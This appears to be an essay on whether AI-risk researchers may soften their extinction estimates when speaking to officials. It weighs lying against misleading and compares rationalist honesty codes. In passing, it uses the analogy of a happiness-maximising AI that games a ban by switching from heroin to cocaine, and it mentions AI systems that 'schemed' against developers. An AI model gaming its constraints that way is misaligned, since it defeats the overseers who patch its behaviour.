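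One explanation is that a liar betrays a particular kind of trust. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan called lying essentially a breach of faith, because the liar gets her victim to rely on her word. Charles Fried compared lying to making a promise and breaking it at the same moment. A misleading speaker gives her word only for what she literally says, which is true.

It seems unfair to hold the listener partly responsible for being misled, as some people do, on the grounds that he drew the false conclusion himself. Conversation would be impossible if we didn't assume that other people's answers were relevant to our questions, and the misleading speaker relies on him to make that assumption. Misleading is arguably even worse than lying, because the speaker exploits his cooperation as well as his trust in her words.

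Jonathan Adler defended a version of the common view in 1997, though he accepted that a speaker who conveys a false implicature directly intends it. Bernard Williams complained in 2002 that people who take comfort in the distinction make a fetish of assertion. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Jennifer Saul argued that, other things being equal, misleading is no better than lying. She suggested that, except in some very special contexts, a person who feels she has to deceive might as well lie. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, her book from the same year, she noted that all sides accept the distinction and disagree only about whether it matters morally.

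Courts are plausibly a special context for evasive answers. In *Bronston v. United States*, a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully answered that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had one himself. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, because his answer was literally true and the lawyer could have asked again. A researcher who is asked for their own estimate and replies "Surveys say about 10%" is giving a very similar answer. But a cross-examining lawyer expects evasion and is paid to notice it, while an official who asks an expert for advice normally doesn't expect to have to watch for it.

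I think the best argument for preferring misleading to lying is that it leaves the official some protection. If he becomes suspicious and asks, "Is 5% your own estimate?", a speaker who refuses to lie has to correct him or visibly avoid the question, while a speaker who is willing to lie can lie again. But this protects him only if he thinks to ask. In a short meeting with somebody who seems candid, he probably won't, and then Saul's conclusion looks right.

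### Silence and withholding

Withholding means leaving something unsaid without trying to create a false belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who doesn't know that the capital of Estonia is Tallinn is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken. Many philosophers would say that keeping a person ignorant isn't deceiving him, but Chisholm and Feehan counted letting someone go on without a true belief as deception.

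Joseph Ellin took a position between these. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which he counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. An official who comes away thinking "she wouldn't tell me" just doesn't know her estimate, while one who comes away thinking "she can't be very worried" is mistaken about it.

It is harder to judge cases where the researcher foresees the mistake but doesn't intend it. Suppose her employer forbids her to give figures, and she knows that the official will probably take her refusal as reassurance. She doesn't benefit from his mistake and would be glad if he guessed correctly. This is still withholding, although it is also softening. She could prevent the mistake by adding "please don't take that as reassurance". If she considers saying this but doesn't because his mistake is convenient,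 it is hard to believe that she wasn't trying to mislead him.

### Lying about a probability

The traditional definition of lying assumes that a speaker either believes a statement or believes it is false. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 30% likely does neither. If she tells the official flatly, "AI isn't going to kill us," she is saying something she thinks is 70% likely to be true, and it is unclear whether she has lied.

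Neri Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, proposes that a speaker lies when she is more confident that her statement is false than that it is true. If Kermit thinks there is a 25% chance of cookies in the jar and tells Elmo that there are some, he lies. By this rule the researcher's flat reassurance is not a lie. Nor is it a lie when a doctor tells a patient "You're going to be fine" while thinking he has a 30% chance of dying, which is uncomfortable because she is seriously misrepresenting her view. Marsili can still blame her for deceiving the patient about her confidence.

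Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, proposes replacing the belief requirement with an accuracy requirement. A speaker would then lie only if she expects a listener who trusts her to end up with a less accurate credence in what she asserted. She regards her own credence as the most accurate available, so she counts a credence as less accurate if it is further from hers. Suppose she is 70% confident that AI won't kill us and the official is 98% confident. If her reassurance takes him to 99%, he has moved further from her credence, so the reassurance meets Krauss's condition for a lie, although it fails Marsili's.

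*Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) gives counterexamples to Krauss's account. If a speaker asserts a claim she is certain is false to a listener who is already certain it is true, his credence can't get any less accurate. On Krauss's account she hasn't lied, but she obviously has. A sincere assertion can also make a listener's credence less accurate. If two people are both 80% sure of something and one of them asserts it, the other may become slightly too confident. Krauss's explanation of what is wrong with lying would then apply to an honest remark.

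Both accounts give a clearer result for "about 10%" if we read it as a claim about the researcher's own credence, which is what the official asked for. The researcher is practically certain that this claim is false, so Marsili would call it a lie. It also meets Krauss's condition, because the official becomes more confident of something the researcher knows to be untrue.

The result changes if we take her to be making a claim about AI. Krauss discusses a similar case in a footnote. A speaker is 60% confident of something and knows that her listener is 90% confident of it. She says that it is false, expecting him to lower his confidence only to about 60%. Krauss thinks most people wouldn't call this a lie, because the speaker is trying to make her listener more accurate. A defender of softening could say the same about the researcher who tells a sceptical official "10%".

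### The accuracy test

We can work out how much more accurate the official becomes. The Brier score is a standard penalty for forecasts. If something happens, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and 100%, and if it doesn't happen, the penalty is the square of the forecast. Lower scores are better. If the speaker's credence is *p* and the listener's is *q*, the speaker expects the listener's penalty to be:

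*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the listener believes. The second is the extra penalty the speaker expects him to receive for disagreeing with her, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*.

The researcher's credence is 30%. An official at 2% has an expected extra penalty of 0.28², or about 0.078. If he trusts her completely and adopts her false "10%", it falls to 0.2², or 0.040. Judged by her credence, the lie removes about half of his expected excess error about AI. But the same lie has a different effect on officials who start from other estimates.

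| Official's credence before | Extra penalty before | Extra penalty after adopting "10%" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.078 | 0.040 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 40% | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 60% | 0.090 | 0.040 |

An official who began at 40% was fairly close to her view, and the lie makes his extra penalty four times as large. By this measure, her "10%" harms anyone who starts between 10% and 50%. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, changes the size of the effect on the officials at 2% and 40%, but not whether it helps or harms them.

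She may know what one official believes, but she can't tailor a television interview to each viewer. If three viewers start at 2%, 20% and 40% and all adopt her "10%", their total extra penalty rises from about 0.098 to 0.120, because the harm to the other two outweighs the help to the sceptic. If they would have believed her true estimate of 30%, stating it would have reduced all three penalties to zero.

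The calculation also relies entirely on her being right. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% would say that moving an official from 2% to 10% made him less accurate. A speaker with a low estimate can defend a lie in the same way, though few people who worry about AI would accept the excuse. Suppose an industry lobbyist believes the risk is 5% and meets a senator who puts it at 40%. If the lobbyist says "my estimate is zero" and the senator believes him, the senator's extra penalty, calculated from the lobbyist's 5%, falls from about 0.123 to 0.003.

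So an answer doesn't become honest by making someone's view of AI more accurate. The official asked for the researcher's estimate because he wanted to weigh it himself, along with her expertise, her motives and whatever other people had told him. If she gives him a false one, she does the weighing for him without telling him. Later, he will compare her "10%" with other experts' figures as though it were real evidence, and when she supports an expensive restriction on AI, he may wonder why someone who puts the risk at 10% wants it so badly.

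Marsili thinks that lies are wrong because the speaker misrepresents her own credence, and that most lies are also wrong because they give the listener an inaccurate one. A researcher who tells a sceptic "10%" when her own estimate is higher misrepresents her credence, but she thinks she is improving his view of AI. She has still lied, even though improving his view might count in favour of doing so.

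It is also hard for the official to discover the error. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, simulated an agent who estimates a coin's bias by watching it land and listening to someone who tells partial lies. The tosses give that agent independent evidence. The official has no series of human extinctions to check an estimate against, so he depends much more on what experts tell him.

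### The six softened answers

These distinctions make it fairly clear how to classify most of the answers the researcher could give when an official who puts the risk at 2% asks what she thinks.

| What she says | Usual verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "About 10%." | Lie | He already knows how to decode it |
| "At least 5%." | Misleading | She adds that her own figure is much higher |
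| "It's a serious risk." | Disputed | Whether she wants him to read a low figure into it |
| "Surveys say about 10%." | Misleading | She adds that she is more worried than that |
| "AI could help terrorists make weapons." | Misleading | She says openly that she is changing the subject |
| "I'd rather not give a number." | Withholding | She is counting on him to feel reassured |

The survey figure and the answer about terrorists mislead here because he asked for her own estimate and will take whatever she says as a guide to it. The survey figure would be a straight answer if he had asked what AI researchers in general believe, and terrorism might be one if he had asked which dangers a new law could reduce soonest.

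"It's a serious risk" is the hardest to classify. If he notices that the phrase fits 2% and 30% equally well, she has only withheld her estimate. If he mistakenly assumes that she means something like his own 2%, whether she misled him depends on whether she wanted him to assume that. She can check by imagining that he replies, "So you mean something like 30%?" If she would be content to say yes, she was probably just being brief or tactful. If the question would spoil her plan, she was relying on him to think the number was lower.

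The same test works for a refusal, but outsiders can't apply it because they can't see what she hoped he would conclude. This is the strongest practical reason for Leahy and Alfour's decision to ignore intentions. Critics can rarely prove what a speaker intended, but anyone can ask what listeners were likely to believe and whether she corrected them. However, a predictable misunderstanding shows only that she softened her estimate. To call her a liar in the ordinary sense, a critic still has to show that she said something she believed was false.

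## Honesty codes proposed by rationalist and effective altruist writers

A speaker usually knows what she wants her listener to conclude, but outsiders rarely do, so she can follow rules that nobody else could enforce. Since 2018, writers on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, have published several such rules. Four of them are relevant to the researcher who puts the risk from AI at 30% and is talking to an official who puts it at 2%.

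### The literal-truth rule

The simplest code is never to say anything one believes is literally false. Eliezer Yudkowsky grew up with this rule and described it in *Meta-Honesty* (Yudkowsky, 2018). He calls it the wizard's code, after Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, in which a wizard may withhold the truth or tell it subtly but never says anything untrue. In his more careful version, a speaker avoids saying things she believes are false when people will probably go on thinking she believes them. She can still quote other people and tell jokes, including jokes that take ten seconds to become obvious.

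Yudkowsky claims three benefits for the rule. People who see someone follow it consistently should find her easier to believe, because lying would mean breaking a serious commitment, though he admits this may be wishful thinking. Checking each sentence also helps her notice the half-truths she tells herself. Finally, he thinks following the rule is good for the soul, or at least for his own.

He had never recommended the rule to anyone, because following it requires quick verbal thinking. On a bad day he can answer "How are you?" with "Getting along", while a slower speaker has to choose between a false "Fine" and an awkward silence. He also doubted that other people value the rule as much as he does, since some experiments suggest that listeners often mind an omission more than a well-meant lie.

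The advantage this rule gives quick speakers is a bigger problem when the subject is AI risk. If two researchers both want to keep an official calm, the more articulate one can usually find a true sentence that does so, while the other may have to choose between lying and admitting that their estimate is 30%. The rule therefore does the least to restrain the people who are best at playing down the risk.

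Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, thinks the rule restrains hardly anyone who has a reason to mislead. His argument in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases* (Davis, 2019) starts from the ambiguity of ordinary language. Nobody would call a member of a study group a liar for saying "Look how far we've come today!" when the group hasn't left the room. So a speaker who asks herself whether a sentence is literally true could be asking whether it is true as her audience will understand it, which is hard to know. Or she could be asking whether anyone could read it in a way that makes it true, and almost any sentence passes that test.

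Davis compares the rule to a patch on a badly designed AI. If engineers build a system to maximise happiness and it starts giving people heroin, they can ban heroin, but it will probably switch to cocaine because it still has the same goal. Similarly, a person who wants to mislead but has sworn not to lie will drift towards citing facts selectively, implying falsehoods and refusing to answer. She may become very good at this while still believing she is honest.

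Davis's main illustration comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. A government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy that has passed every test. It issues a statement that a sudden crack "may appear" after heavy use, that nobody can entirely rule out an unknown molecular reaction, and that further study would be valuable. Davis imagines a young scientist drafting this statement under pressure from his boss and checking that each sentence is true. Every sentence is true, but the public concludes that the alloy is dangerous.

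Someone could write a reassuring statement about AI in the same way: "Nobody can calculate the probability of extinction. Some distinguished researchers put it below 1%. Further study would be valuable." A researcher who puts the probability at 30% could sign this without breaking the literal-truth rule, and an official whose estimate was 2% before reading it would probably keep that estimate. If he knew she was trying to calm him, he might reason that she would have made a stronger statement about a really safe technology. But he trusts her as an expert, so he doesn't read the statement that way.

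Yudkowsky thinks the rule makes people who follow it more truthful with themselves, and Davis thinks that under pressure it trains them to mislead. Neither has data on this, but both effects are plausible and could easily occur in different people. Davis's objection holds even if the rule changes nobody's character, because the rule allows misleading statements from the start. Leahy and Alfour criticised people in AI safety who were "tactical" in public but avoided outright lies, and those people were already following the rule.

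Davis does see some value in the literal-truth rule when people are in conflict, since an enemy who can only select harmful truths can do less damage than one who can also invent falsehoods. He has no better code to offer. Under the rule, the researcher can't say "about 10%", but she can give any of the other five softened answers.

### Meta-honesty

Yudkowsky wanted to replace the literal-truth rule because he wouldn't always follow it. If Nazis asked him whether he was hiding Jews in his attic, he would lie, and he believes even extremely honest people would agree that he should. A code he would break in such a clear case seemed to him a weak basis for trust.

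One way to avoid lying is Glomarization, consistently refusing to confirm or deny something whether or not there is anything to hide. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA gave this kind of answer about. It works for narrow subjects where people expect it. If a navy never says which of its submarines carry nuclear weapons, nobody learns anything from a particular refusal.

A policy of refusing to confirm or deny doesn't work in ordinary life. Suppose a woman spent last night hiding a fugitive, and a friend asks what she was doing. If she says "I can't confirm or deny that", she gives herself away, unless she also says it after evenings when she stayed at home. She might one day have to conceal almost anything, so to be consistent she would have to refuse nearly every question about her life. The police are also unlikely to know about her policy or to be persuaded by it.

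A question about p(doom) is more like the question about submarines, because it is narrow and many experts decline to answer it. The researcher can make it her policy never to give a number, as long as she would also refuse if her number were reassuring. Yudkowsky says that an honest person should use Glomarization instead of lying where it is practical. So a researcher who thinks 30% is too alarming to say can't claim she had no choice but to say 10%.

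Meta-honesty is Yudkowsky's rule for cases that Glomarization can't cover. It requires a person to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person would be and, if asked, to describe frankly and accurately when she would lie. Before lying, she should ask herself whether she would publicly defend the lie, including to people who have never heard of meta-honesty, as one that even an unusually honest person ought to tell.

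Yudkowsky worried that readers would remember only the second part. He warned in capital letters that meta-honesty does not mean people may lie as long as they are honest about when they would lie, and added, "It's not an escape hatch." He asked anyone who writes about the idea to include the first part.

Meta-honesty also limits what people may ask. Someone who suspects a friend of robbing a bank shouldn't ask, "Would you lie about robbing a bank?" to trick the friend into confessing. The friend may decline to answer, or answer a more general question instead. An official could fairly ask the researcher, "Do you ever give officials a lower number than you believe?" If he asked whether she was doing it at that moment, she could say the question was too specific. But few officials know these conventions, and most would find that reply very suspicious.

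#### Announcing that one understates

If a researcher says openly that she always divides her estimate by three when she talks to officials, she gains nothing by understating it, because an official who has heard this can multiply by three.

She could be less predictable by announcing that in half of her meetings, chosen at random, she gives a third of her real estimate. An official who knows this hears "10%". If he already thought she was equally likely to believe 10% or 30%, his best guess stays at 20%. He then underestimates her worry by 10 points if she believes 30%, and overestimates it by 10 points if she believes 10%. She hasn't misled him on average, but he has learned less than he would have from honest figures, and she can no longer make him believe "10%" when it is true.

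If a searcher knows that a person hiding a fugitive in her attic would say "no" whether or not anyone was there, he learns nothing from her answer, and it doesn't give the fugitive away. The researcher, by contrast, wants the official to learn something from her number and act on it, so her lie works only if he trusts it. She can gain from understating her estimate to officials who haven't heard her announcement, but the announcement doesn't make that honest. Yudkowsky accepts that even a listener who has discussed the code at length won't remember every exception, and he says that lying to such a person is still deception.

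She could argue that her lie is easier to defend than the one about the attic, because everyone's life is at stake, not just one person's. But the searcher intends to harm someone, while the official has come for advice. One of Yudkowsky's own examples also counts against her. He asks whether he would conceal a bank robbery he had committed during a temporary mental breakdown. After some agonising, he decides that he might, but that he would have to tell people who were working with him and to whom his reliability directly mattered. An official who will use the researcher's estimate in a decision seems to be in a similar position to those people. I doubt that many unusually honest people would defend giving the official a false one.

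She could announce some other policies and still benefit from them. For example, if she tells the official, "I don't give officials a number, because then we only talk about the number," he knows that she is holding something back, and they can still spend the meeting on safety tests.

#### Meta-honesty in practice

Ben Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, calls the rule a good extension of ordinary honesty but doubts that a community could use it as a shared standard. Pace, who helps run LessWrong, had to reread Yudkowsky's essay several times before he felt he understood it, and at first he thought it allowed people to lie if they were open about it. He expected that if someone announced "I'm not honest, but I'm meta-honest", everyone present would conclude that honesty was now optional. He also feared that people would accuse each other of breaking a rule they understood differently.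 Pace later backed away from part of this argument, but his first reading shows how easily people can mistake the code for an excuse to lie, as Yudkowsky warned.

We have one detailed account of somebody trying to follow the rule rigorously, *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* by the pseudonymous GradientDissenter (2025). The author became more honest, and mostly stopped inventing excuses for being late and pretending to have heard of things. But hardly anyone asked the author when they would lie, and the few who did were usually playing a game, with questions such as "would you tell me if you murdered someone". The author recalls one serious enquiry, and about four occasions when somebody clearly gave their word more weight because of the policy. They valued all the benefits they knew of at less than a thousand dollars, and wouldn't go out of their way to recommend the practice to most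 people.

This is one person's recollection, with no comparison, but two details matter for AI risk. If friends in a community that cares about honesty almost never ask when someone would lie, a busy official won't either. The second part of meta-honesty will therefore do little to protect him, and he has to rely on the first. GradientDissenter also found that people seldom doubted the author's honesty but did doubt whether the author was competent or well informed. Similarly, an official who hears "30%" is more likely to wonder whether the researcher is a crank than whether she is lying, and a reputation for honesty won't settle that.

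Meta-honesty clearly rules out saying "about 10%". It has no exact rule for the true but misleading answers, so whether they are acceptable depends on the judgement of an unusually honest person. Such a person probably wouldn't say "at least 5%" to someone who sincerely asked for her estimate.

### The onion test

The onion test deals directly with true statements that mislead. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, Messinger and Critch (2022) compare a person or an organisation to an onion, with public information on the outside and more private information further in. A person passes if each layer "hides but does not mislead about the information hidden within". People may learn new things as they get to know her better or rise in her organisation, but the kinds of things she had hidden shouldn't shock them.

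A man who says "I usually treat my health information as private" passes the test if a friend later learns that he has gout and diabetes, but fails if the friend learns that he runs a cocaine dealership, because nothing he said suggested a secret of that kind. A man also fails if he asks to take notes on a conversation and then uses them to mock the other person in a group chat with 12 people. He would have passed if he had said beforehand that he wanted to share his unfiltered thoughts with colleagues.

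Andrew Critch, who came up with the test, thinks that most people and institutions fail it gradually, by removing whatever might offend from the outer layer and leaving it in the inner ones. An organisation could easily soften its risk estimates this way without anyone deciding to deceive. It might cut an alarming number from one briefing and a blunt sentence from the next, each time for a sensible reason, until its leaflets described AI as a technology with "important challenges" while its staff discussed extinction among themselves. Chana Messinger uses the test to look for such gaps by asking what insiders know that would shock outsiders.

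The researcher can apply it by imagining that the official joins her team next month and hears her say "30%" to a colleague. If she had told him "at least 5%", he would probably feel misled. He would feel the same about the survey figure and the remark about terrorists. But if she had said, "I'm keeping my own number out of this, and I'm more worried than most people you'll meet", he would have little reason to be shocked.

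The test is less clear about a bare refusal. A reviewer whose comments appear below Messinger and Critch's post imagined someone saying "I usually keep my financial state private". One listener might think that he was poor, and another that he was rich and didn't want to boast. A friend who had repeatedly paid for the speaker's dinner might be annoyed to find out that he was rich, even though the speaker had said what kind of information he was hiding. If the researcher says only "I'd rather not give a number", the official is in the friend's position. He knows that she is hiding a number, but its size may still shock him.

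What people already expect also matters. Messinger and Critch say that if mocking group chats were normal, nobody would have to mention them. One commenter complained that this reduces the test to "they should have known what they were getting into", since a speaker can always say that the listener was naive. A campaigner could claim that every official knows campaigners shade their numbers. She would need evidence that the official in question knew this. If he did, she had little reason to shade hers.

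Warning someone that you are hiding something can reveal much of the secret. A woman planning a surprise party can't tell her friend that she is hiding something about his birthday without spoiling part of the surprise. Similarly, a researcher who says "I won't give you my number, as you'd find it alarming" reveals most of what she wanted to hide. She can still give a warning if she only wants to avoid arguing about the exact figure, but not if she wants her listener to underestimate how worried she is. Critch says he has used the onion model since 2008 without telling a lie, so at least one person has found it workable, though the only evidence is his own account.

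### Deep honesty

Three anonymous writers, listed on LessWrong under the pseudonym Aletheophile, proposed a more demanding standard in May 2024. A deeply honest person, in their account, explains what she actually believes and lets the listener decide how to react. They use "shallow honesty" to mean not saying things one knows to be false, which still allows a person to choose which true things to say for the effect she wants.

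Their main reason is that the listener knows things the speaker doesn't. If an employee tells her manager what is really wrong with a project, the manager may know a way round the problem. Similarly, the official may know that several of his colleagues already favour a strict law on AI, and that "30%" would help him persuade the rest. A researcher who gives him a smaller number to seem reasonable will never find this out.

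They also point out that a speaker who manages other people's reactions rarely learns when this has failed. An intelligent listener who notices a sales pitch has no reason to mention it, because the speaker might only get better at pitching. He trusts her less and has to work out for himself what she thinks. The researcher could leave a meeting believing "at least 5%" had been well received, when the official had decided she was hiding something. They support this with examples and experience but no measurements, so we can't say how often it happens.

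The researcher may still avoid a topic. She can warn the official that she is simplifying, that she is biased, or that she would rather not discuss extinction. But she may not steer him away from the subject without telling him. If she expects him to draw an important false conclusion from something she says, she should warn him or correct it. She could therefore talk about terrorism for the whole meeting if she began by saying, "This isn't the danger that worries me most, but it's the one your bill could do something about."

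The anonymous authors admitted that hiding their names departed from deep honesty, and explained that signing the post might have looked like an attempt to make people trust them personally.

They set limits on deep honesty, which is something to practise more in some situations than in others. It doesn't oblige anyone to share every relevant detail, to tell a cashier what she would tell a therapist, or to say hurtful things when silence would be kinder. People may also refuse to help someone who wants information in order to cause harm, or who is looking for words to twist. A researcher could reasonably tell a hostile interviewer less than she would tell the official, but she still couldn't give the interviewer a false number.

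When a speaker and listener see the world very differently and have little time, the speaker should improve the listener's understanding in ways he would endorse with moderately more context, without assuming that he would come to share her whole outlook. So the researcher can't justify lowering her stated estimate to "10%" by supposing that the official would thank her if he understood AI as well as she does, because that assumes he would agree with her.

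Speaking to several audiences at once is harder, because they need different things. "Deep Honesty" distinguishes active deep honesty, which means giving the listener whatever information he would most want, from passive deep honesty, which only means not trying to push him towards a conclusion. A speaker may be able to be actively honest with only one audience at a time, but she can be passively honest with all of them. In a television interview, the researcher might explain her estimate mainly for viewers who have never heard of the subject, and leave out technical assumptions that an official would want, which she can give him separately. But she can't choose a number according to which group she hopes to calm.

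Deep honesty is hard for someone whose work is persuasion. A campaigner who meets an official to win his support for a bill would be pretending if she claimed not to care how he reacted. The authors advise being open about one's bias, so she can say, "I'm here to argue for compulsory testing, and my own estimate of the risk is about 30%", and he can allow for her motives. However, she may lose the vote by saying it. The authors concede that deep honesty is a risk, sometimes a large one, and that practising it can require something like faith. That is not a good enough reason to say "30%" for someone who is confident it will end the meeting.

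This rule is also hard to check. They suggest that the speaker ask herself whether a statement felt honest as she said it, and they note that stress can make people worse judges of this. Someone who has persuaded herself that she is only being tactful could break the rule for years without noticing. A journalist can catch a researcher breaking the literal-truth rule by comparing "about 10%" with what she told her colleagues, but he has no way to find out whether her choice of topic felt honest to her.

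### The four codes and the six answers

None of these writers considered the six softened answers, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their rules. The verdicts are for a case in which the official has sincerely asked for the researcher's own estimate.

| What she says | Literal-truth rule | Meta-honesty | Onion test | Deep honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 10%." | No | No | No | No |
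| "At least 5%." | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| "It's a serious risk." | Yes | Depends what she wants him to think | Only if "30%" wouldn't shock him later | Only if she isn't managing his reaction |
| "Surveys say about 10%." | Yes | Probably not | No | Only if she adds that she is more worried |
| "AI could help terrorists make weapons." | Yes | Probably not | No | Only if she says she is changing the subject |
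| "I'd rather not give a number." | Yes | Yes, if she would also hide a low one | Only if he won't be shocked later | Yes, if she warns him not to feel reassured |

All four codes forbid her to state a false figure, but none requires her to reveal her real one. She can satisfy them all by saying, "I don't give a number to anyone, but please don't take that as reassurance." Only the literal-truth rule freely allows her to say "at least 5%" and let the official think she means about 5%. Under the other three, she would normally have to add that her own figure is much higher.

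## The case for fitting the emphasis to the audience

People who advise moderation defend choosing which danger to raise first, which law to ask for and how much of a short meeting to spend on extinction. Few of them would defend telling an official "about 10%" when they believe the risk is 30%. All four honesty codes leave some room for these choices of emphasis, and the arguments for them are better than critics usually admit.

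### Campaigning for a second-best policy

Someone who thinks the minimum wage should be $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because she expects $15 to pass. Daniel, who objected to the word "lie" in a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post, gave this example and said it "isn't remotely dishonest" unless she misrepresents her preference for $20 elsewhere. Her support for $15 is sincere because she prefers it to the present wage, and people know that campaigners rarely ask for everything they want. Similarly, a researcher who would like the world to stop building AGI can sincerely tell an official, "This testing law would reduce the risk, and I hope you'll vote for it."

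The comparison is weaker if the official thinks of her as an expert rather than a campaigner. He expects a trade union to ask for what it can get but a scientist to recommend what the danger calls for, so he may infer that testing would be enough. $15 also gives workers most of what $20 would, whereas a testing law might leave most of the risk in place. If she thinks the law would cut the risk from 30% to 27%, and he believes he has dealt with the problem, he has badly misunderstood her. She can prevent this by adding, "It's a start, and I'd go much further."

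She also has to believe that the second-best policy would help. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, uses carbon pricing as an example in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. An advocate who prefers a carbon tax can accept tradable permits to win wider support if she thinks they would also work, but not if she thinks they are fundamentally flawed.

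### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

The responsible scaling policies that Leahy and Alfour attacked in 2023 are a real example of a second-best policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that each one sets conditions under which a company would have to stop deploying or scaling up its models until its protections improve. METR, then part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, thought widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

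Leahy and Alfour accused supporters of secretly wanting a stop. They also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that the Alignment Research Center had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. If many people in that middle ground privately wanted a moratorium, the label misled officials about what informed people thought. Leahy and Alfour challenged people to say so publicly if they believed that a saner world would stop.

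In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that developers were not prepared to work with very powerful AI, and that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. He also thought a sufficiently competent state would introduce regulation at once. But he considered the current risk low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to greater danger. He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West than about a worldwide pause that also covered hardware. Under a Western pause, chips would keep accumulating, which would allow developers to catch up faster later, and development might move to countries with looser rules.

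So Christiano wasn't hiding a simple belief that everyone should stop. His argument for responsible scaling policies combines the second-best argument with a prediction. He had mostly promoted the policies where the likely alternative was less action, and he expected them to make regulation easier by giving governments existing practices to build on. If he had expected the opposite, he would have had "significant reservations". A critic commented on the post that the policies create a perception of safety without providing it, and help companies avoid being held to account. The critic may be right, but in that case Christiano backed a bad policy because his forecast was wrong, not because he was concealing his views.

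Christiano was also open about how much danger the policies would leave. He thought very good ones could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A reader of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, called this claim "wild" because so much depends on how hard the underlying problem is. Christiano accepted that people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". Earlier that year he had put the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people at 11%, and a tenth of that is about 1%, so he doesn't seem to have lowered his estimate for this piece. He also suggested that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name if it gave people a false sense of security.

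Holden Karnofsky, who was also helping get companies to adopt these policies, published his own views on a pause in *We're not ready* after several people told him doing so would help. He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

These posts are better evidence against the accusation of secrecy than against the complaint that people stated their milder views more loudly. An official who hears ten speeches about responsible scaling and never visits the Effective Altruism Forum will misunderstand what the speakers want, even though they have published it. His impression depends on what they said to him in person, and we don't have a record of that.

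### Questions about a bill

If an official asks, "Would this clause catch a dangerous model?", an answer about the clause is relevant and complete. The official hasn't asked how likely extinction is, and a researcher who insisted on giving her estimate first would be a poor adviser.

However, some facts are important enough to volunteer. If a landlord asks an engineer about a fire door, she will normally just answer the question. But if she thought there was a 30% chance that the building would collapse, the landlord would expect her to mention it.

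Her estimate also affects how much the bill matters. A bill that cuts the risk by a tenth removes 0.2 percentage points if the risk is 2%, and 3 points if it is 30%. An official deciding whether to use his limited time on this bill or on one about housing needs her number, even if he doesn't think to ask for it, while one who only wants to know how the clause works does not.

Mentioning extinction at the start of a meeting mostly solves this problem. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with the LessWrong user hath, Akash Wasil describes 50 to 70 meetings he held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. He told congressional staff that he was focusing on global security risks from advanced AI. Once the center had published a statement on extinction that he had helped draft, he mentioned that too. The staff often asked more about extinction,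 but they also asked about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China, and many wanted to see draft legislation. Wasil could spend the rest of the meeting on deepfakes without hiding anything, because the staff already knew why he had come.

He did play down loss of control over AI, which he included in a longer list of dangers and rarely emphasised. "I didn't hide it," he wrote, but he said he would probably emphasise it more if he did the meetings again. A list can mislead slightly if the speaker is much more worried about one item than the others, because listeners tend to assume the items matter about equally. In a later comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he said he had moved towards explaining sudden jumps in AI capabilities and AI that automates AI research, and that there was now more interest in this.

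### Short meetings and mistaken inferences

Officials have little time, and a frightening claim without an explanation can give them new misconceptions. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, who mostly work on constituency problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Someone with that experience who hears that an AI system "schemed" against its developers may think the speaker is claiming that it is conscious or evil.

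García Martínez therefore advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk". She starts with the 2023 statement on extinction, shows which scientists and company heads signed it, and explains that developers train these systems without fully understanding how they work. Then she describes how people could lose control of them. The parliamentarian still hears about extinction early in a 45-minute briefing, and García Martínez changes only the order of the points and how much she explains. She also says that anyone who believes humanity faces an extinction risk helps nobody by concealing it.

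A shortage of time justifies this kind of preparation but not a smaller number, since "30%" takes no longer to say than "10%". If the conversation is too short for the researcher to explain that the number is a personal judgement, she has a better reason to leave it out. She would still have to avoid reassuring him.

Stephen John, a philosopher of science, defends managing what an audience hears on more radical grounds. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. According to Moore (2018), a critic of the paper, John thinks lay people who trust experts implicitly judge both that they should accept claims that meet scientific standards and that scientific institutions work well enough for the claims scientists announce to have met them. Seeing how scientists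 work can undermine the second judgement even when the science is sound. John compares this to a sausage factory, where letting the public see inside doesn't necessarily increase sales.

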